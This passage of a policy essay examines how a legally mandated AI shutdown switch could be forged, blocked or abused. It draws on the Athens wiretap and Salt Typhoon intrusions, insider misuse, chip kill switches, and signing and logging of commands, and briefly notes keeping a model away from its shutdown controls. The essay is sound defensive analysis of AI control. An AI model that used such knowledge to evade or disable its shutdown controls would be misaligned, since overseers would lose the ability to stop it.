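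The bill does not require companies to secure the shutdown command. The Secretary could require it by rule, but the only standards the bill mentions are voluntary. The heavy daily fine for disobeying an order also gives staff a reason to obey a convincing forged order immediately. The Secretary would have to consider a company's good faith before setting a fine, so taking ten minutes to verify an order would probably be safe, but the engineer on duty may not know that.

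### The Athens wiretaps

The closest evidence comes from lawful wiretapping, a function that telephone companies also build in for officials to use later. US law has required this since 1994. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones. According to Prevelakis and Spinellis in *The Athens Affair*, the targets included the prime minister, senior ministers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

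Vodafone's exchanges ran software from the Swedish company Ericsson. One part copied a customer's calls and sent the copy to the police. A second, optional part let staff enter court orders and kept a record, so that an auditor could compare the active taps with the authorized ones. In early 2003 Vodafone installed an upgrade that included the first part, but it had not bought the second, so the network could tap phones without the usual software for authorizing and recording taps.

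Shortly before the Athens Olympics in August 2004, the intruders began altering the exchanges' software while it was running. Their program started taps directly, sent copies of the calls to other mobile phones and hid itself from the list of active programs. They could turn off an exchange's log by typing six spaces after an ordinary command.

In January 2005 the intruders updated their program and accidentally blocked some text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. The exchanges regularly saved copies of all their programs and data, and Ericsson found the list of tapped numbers and the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorized code in these copies. Older copies showed how long the tapping had lasted and who had called whom.

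In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. Vodafone had removed the program at once, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace the phones receiving the calls. The exchanges kept their logs for only five days, and Vodafone later erased other access records during an upgrade. Help from an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but investigators found no conclusive evidence of it. Vodafone's head of network planning died in an apparent suicide the day after the company ordered the program removed, but nobody has established a connection.

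Spinellis's blog post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* cites security researcher Matt Blaze's view that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. The phone exchange case also shows the danger of installing such a function without the software that controls it. An AI developer could avoid this mistake by ensuring that every shutdown command must pass through the software that checks and records approvals.

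### Salt Typhoon

In 2024, American investigators discovered that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into telephone and internet companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) counts at least nine major US providers among the victims, including Verizon and AT&T. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

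A list of AI accounts that the Secretary of Homeland Security wanted to suspend would be valuable to spies because it could reveal whom the government is watching. For example, a hacking group could learn from the list that American officials had identified it.

Accounts differ on whether the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) relayed reports that they had entered three companies by exploiting those systems. But in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily started there in every case. Forensic analysis of two victims indicated that the hackers had explored other parts of the network first. Many of the breached systems kept inadequate logs, so investigators may never learn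 how the hackers entered some of the companies.

*Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), attributes the intrusions to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The better-supported account is therefore that ordinary poor security let the hackers in, and that the wiretap systems were among their targets. A developer's shutdown controls would face a similar risk if they shared a network with its office computers.

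Government systems are also targets. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal logs on a system that holds surveillance records, AP reported. The bureau later classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). An intruder in the computer systems of the office that issues shutdown orders might be able to send a false order that looked genuine.

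However, a shutdown switch is less useful to spies than a wiretap, which becomes more valuable the longer it goes unnoticed. Customers would notice an unauthorized shutdown immediately, and the developer could usually reverse it. The switch would mainly attract someone who needed a model to be off at a particular moment.

Three decades after Congress required the wiretapping function, officials still disagree about how far that law requires companies to protect it. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the law obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It rescinded the ruling that November, arguing that the relevant section covers only interception within a carrier's switching premises and that voluntary cooperation worked better. Commissioner Gomez countered in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the attack had shown how few incentives force companies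 to fix such weaknesses. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that the bill two senators introduced in September 2026 would also rely on voluntary standards. Congress could avoid a similar dispute over AI by passing one law that requires developers both to build a shutdown switch and to secure it.

### Employees and executives

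*Systems security and integrity*, a section of the 1994 U.S. wiretapping law, requires both lawful authorization and a deliberate act by a carrier's employee for any tap inside the carrier's switching premises. An FCC rule, *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021), makes a senior officer responsible for ensuring this and requires staff to have the company's authorization as well as legal authorization. Neither a police officer acting without the company nor an engineer acting without legal authority can therefore lawfully start such a tap.

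The AI Kill Switch Act would also divide control, because the government would issue the order and the company would operate the switch. But a developer can also stop its model without an order, so it needs a separate safeguard against its own staff. An engineer might shut a model down out of anger or for a bribe. Misuse by an executive is harder to define, because a chief executive who threatens to withdraw a model during a contract dispute may be abusing the switch or declining to do business.

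Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes misuse harder but can slow an urgent response. Suppose each person on call has a 1 percent chance each year of misusing their access or losing control of it to an attacker, and an 80 percent chance of answering an alert within five minutes, and that all these chances are independent.

| People on call | Approvals needed | Yearly chance that a false command is possible | Chance of enough answers within five minutes |
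|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1% | 99.3% |

With three people on call, requiring a second approval makes a false command about a hundred times less likely, but one emergency in ten has to wait. If the developer pays two more people to be on call, most of that delay goes away, and a false command is still about 30 times less likely than with a single approval.

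The calculation fails if one event can compromise several people at once. An attacker who takes over the company's login system could impersonate all five, and a chief executive could pressure two subordinates. At least one approver should therefore use a separate login system and report to someone other than the chief executive, such as the board.

### Switches in chips

Some proposals would put controls in the chips that run AI models. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would require Nvidia and other manufacturers to include technology for detecting smuggled chips. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that the bill leaves room for remote kill switches later. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a proposal for location checks and restrictions on starting chips, intended to stop smuggling to China.

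In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected kill switches, arguing that one in every chip would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars. Reber compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

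Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with stored keys. Researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system, and people lost confidence in its security. A kill switch would stop a machine rather than reveal its user's messages, but it too would give attackers a reason to steal whatever secret the government used to operate it.

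Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose such controls, because Chinese customers would hesitate to buy chips that the US government could turn off. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that after the United States lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chips, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether they contained backdoors. Reber's argument isn't wrong just because Nvidia has a commercial interest in it, but that interest is a reason to check it carefully.

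Supporters of chip controls point to phones that can be located or wiped remotely. Reber replies that the owner controls these features and can choose not to use them, as California's phone law also allows. But a control that the owner can turn off is useless against an owner who smuggled the chip. A location check can also work without any way to stop the chip, so the case against kill switches does not rule out tracking. Reber's warning about "secret" backdoors doesn't fit these controls well either, since Congress would require them openly.

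A switch in hardware the customer owns is much riskier than one in a service the developer runs. The developer already controls the service, whereas a remote switch in the hardware would give someone else a new power over the customer's machine. Stopping a chip could stop everything running on it, including software unrelated to the dangerous model. A developer can often repair a fault in its own service within hours, but a hardware fault may remain until the owner replaces the chip.

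A chip switch could stop stolen and open-weight copies that the developer cannot reach. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not cover a company that only sells chips, so Reber's objections apply much less to that bill.

### Dependence on another country's models

A foreign government does not need to break into a developer's systems if the developer must obey its laws. In a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, British MPs cited both the June 2026 order and the kill switches in Chinese buses, but the two involve different kinds of dependence. The buses belonged to their operators, so a foreign cutoff would depend on access that the manufacturer had kept after the sale, while Anthropic needed no such access to withdraw its own service.

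Chi Onwurah, one of those MPs, said that seven years of written questions had not established how much the British government depends on Amazon and Microsoft, because nobody tracks this across departments.

Businesses are worried too. ITPro cites a Proton survey in which 74 percent of respondents feared losing access to services, and some considered this a bigger risk than ransomware. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, said that Britain was giving foreign powers "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. Proton and Civo both sell alternatives to the large American providers, so they benefit from this concern.

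The June order did not rely on a mandatory switch, so repealing or rejecting a shutdown law would not protect foreign users. But a more precise shutdown mechanism could make them easier to cut off. Americans also lost access to the models in June, and some objected publicly. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, officials would have faced less opposition at home. Foreign users, such as a hospital in Leeds, are therefore safer if Washington cannot cut them off without also cutting off Americans.

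Running an American company's model in a British data center would not protect customers from a shutdown ordered by the American government, because the company would still have to obey. A customer could arrange a backup with a developer in another country, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. A foreign government could not shut down the open-weight model by ordering its developer to do so, but neither could British officials if the model were dangerous.

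### Protecting the command

An official can make an order hard to forge by signing it digitally with a secret key. The developer uses the matching public key to check who signed the order and whether anyone has changed it. The order should name the model, the action and an expiry time, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old order or apply it to another model. Checking the signature takes less than a second but cannot detect a stolen key, so for a broad order the developer should also call the official on a number it already has, which might take several minutes.

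Shutdown commands should travel over a separate network. After Salt Typhoon, American and allied agencies advised telephone companies to manage their equipment over a network completely isolated from their main ones, Nextgov reported. An AI developer could do the same, which would also help keep the model away from the controls. But staff seldom use such a network and may lose time if they forget how to use it, so drills should include it.

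Designers also have to decide what the model does if the shutdown channel fails. If it keeps running, an attacker can prevent a shutdown by cutting the connection, but if it stops automatically, cutting the connection lets an attacker cause one. Stopping is the safer choice for an experimental agent in a laboratory, but a model that hospitals rely on should probably keep running while staff try a second channel.

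A developer can keep shutdown fast by requiring fewer approvals for a brief stop. One person could pause a model for 15 minutes, and service would then resume unless a second person extended the pause. A stolen password could then cause only a short outage, provided the system blocked the same account from pausing the model again. Deleting the weights should require more approvals and a waiting period, since it is irreversible and rarely urgent once the model has stopped.

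Automatic logging adds almost no delay, but the log has to be kept where an intruder can't reach it. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest using a separate monitoring computer with its own software. Independent reviewers should be able to read the logs without asking the developer or the agency that issues orders, because either may prefer to hide its mistakes.

Gallagher reports that CISA, which would administer the AI Kill Switch Act, commissioned a 2022 report that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, then withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions. He may have overstated the case, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not entered through an old signaling protocol, one of the weaknesses the report identified. Publishing every weakness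 could also help attackers. Reviewers could instead examine the logs in confidence and publish the number and type of failures.

Requiring an outside reviewer to approve a shutdown command could seriously delay the shutdown, while reviewing the logs afterward would not. Investigating a false command can also slow the return to service, because investigators may want to leave the intruder's access open long enough to trace it, while the developer wants to close it and reconnect customers. Saving a complete copy of the control system before repairing it would preserve much of the evidence with only a short delay.
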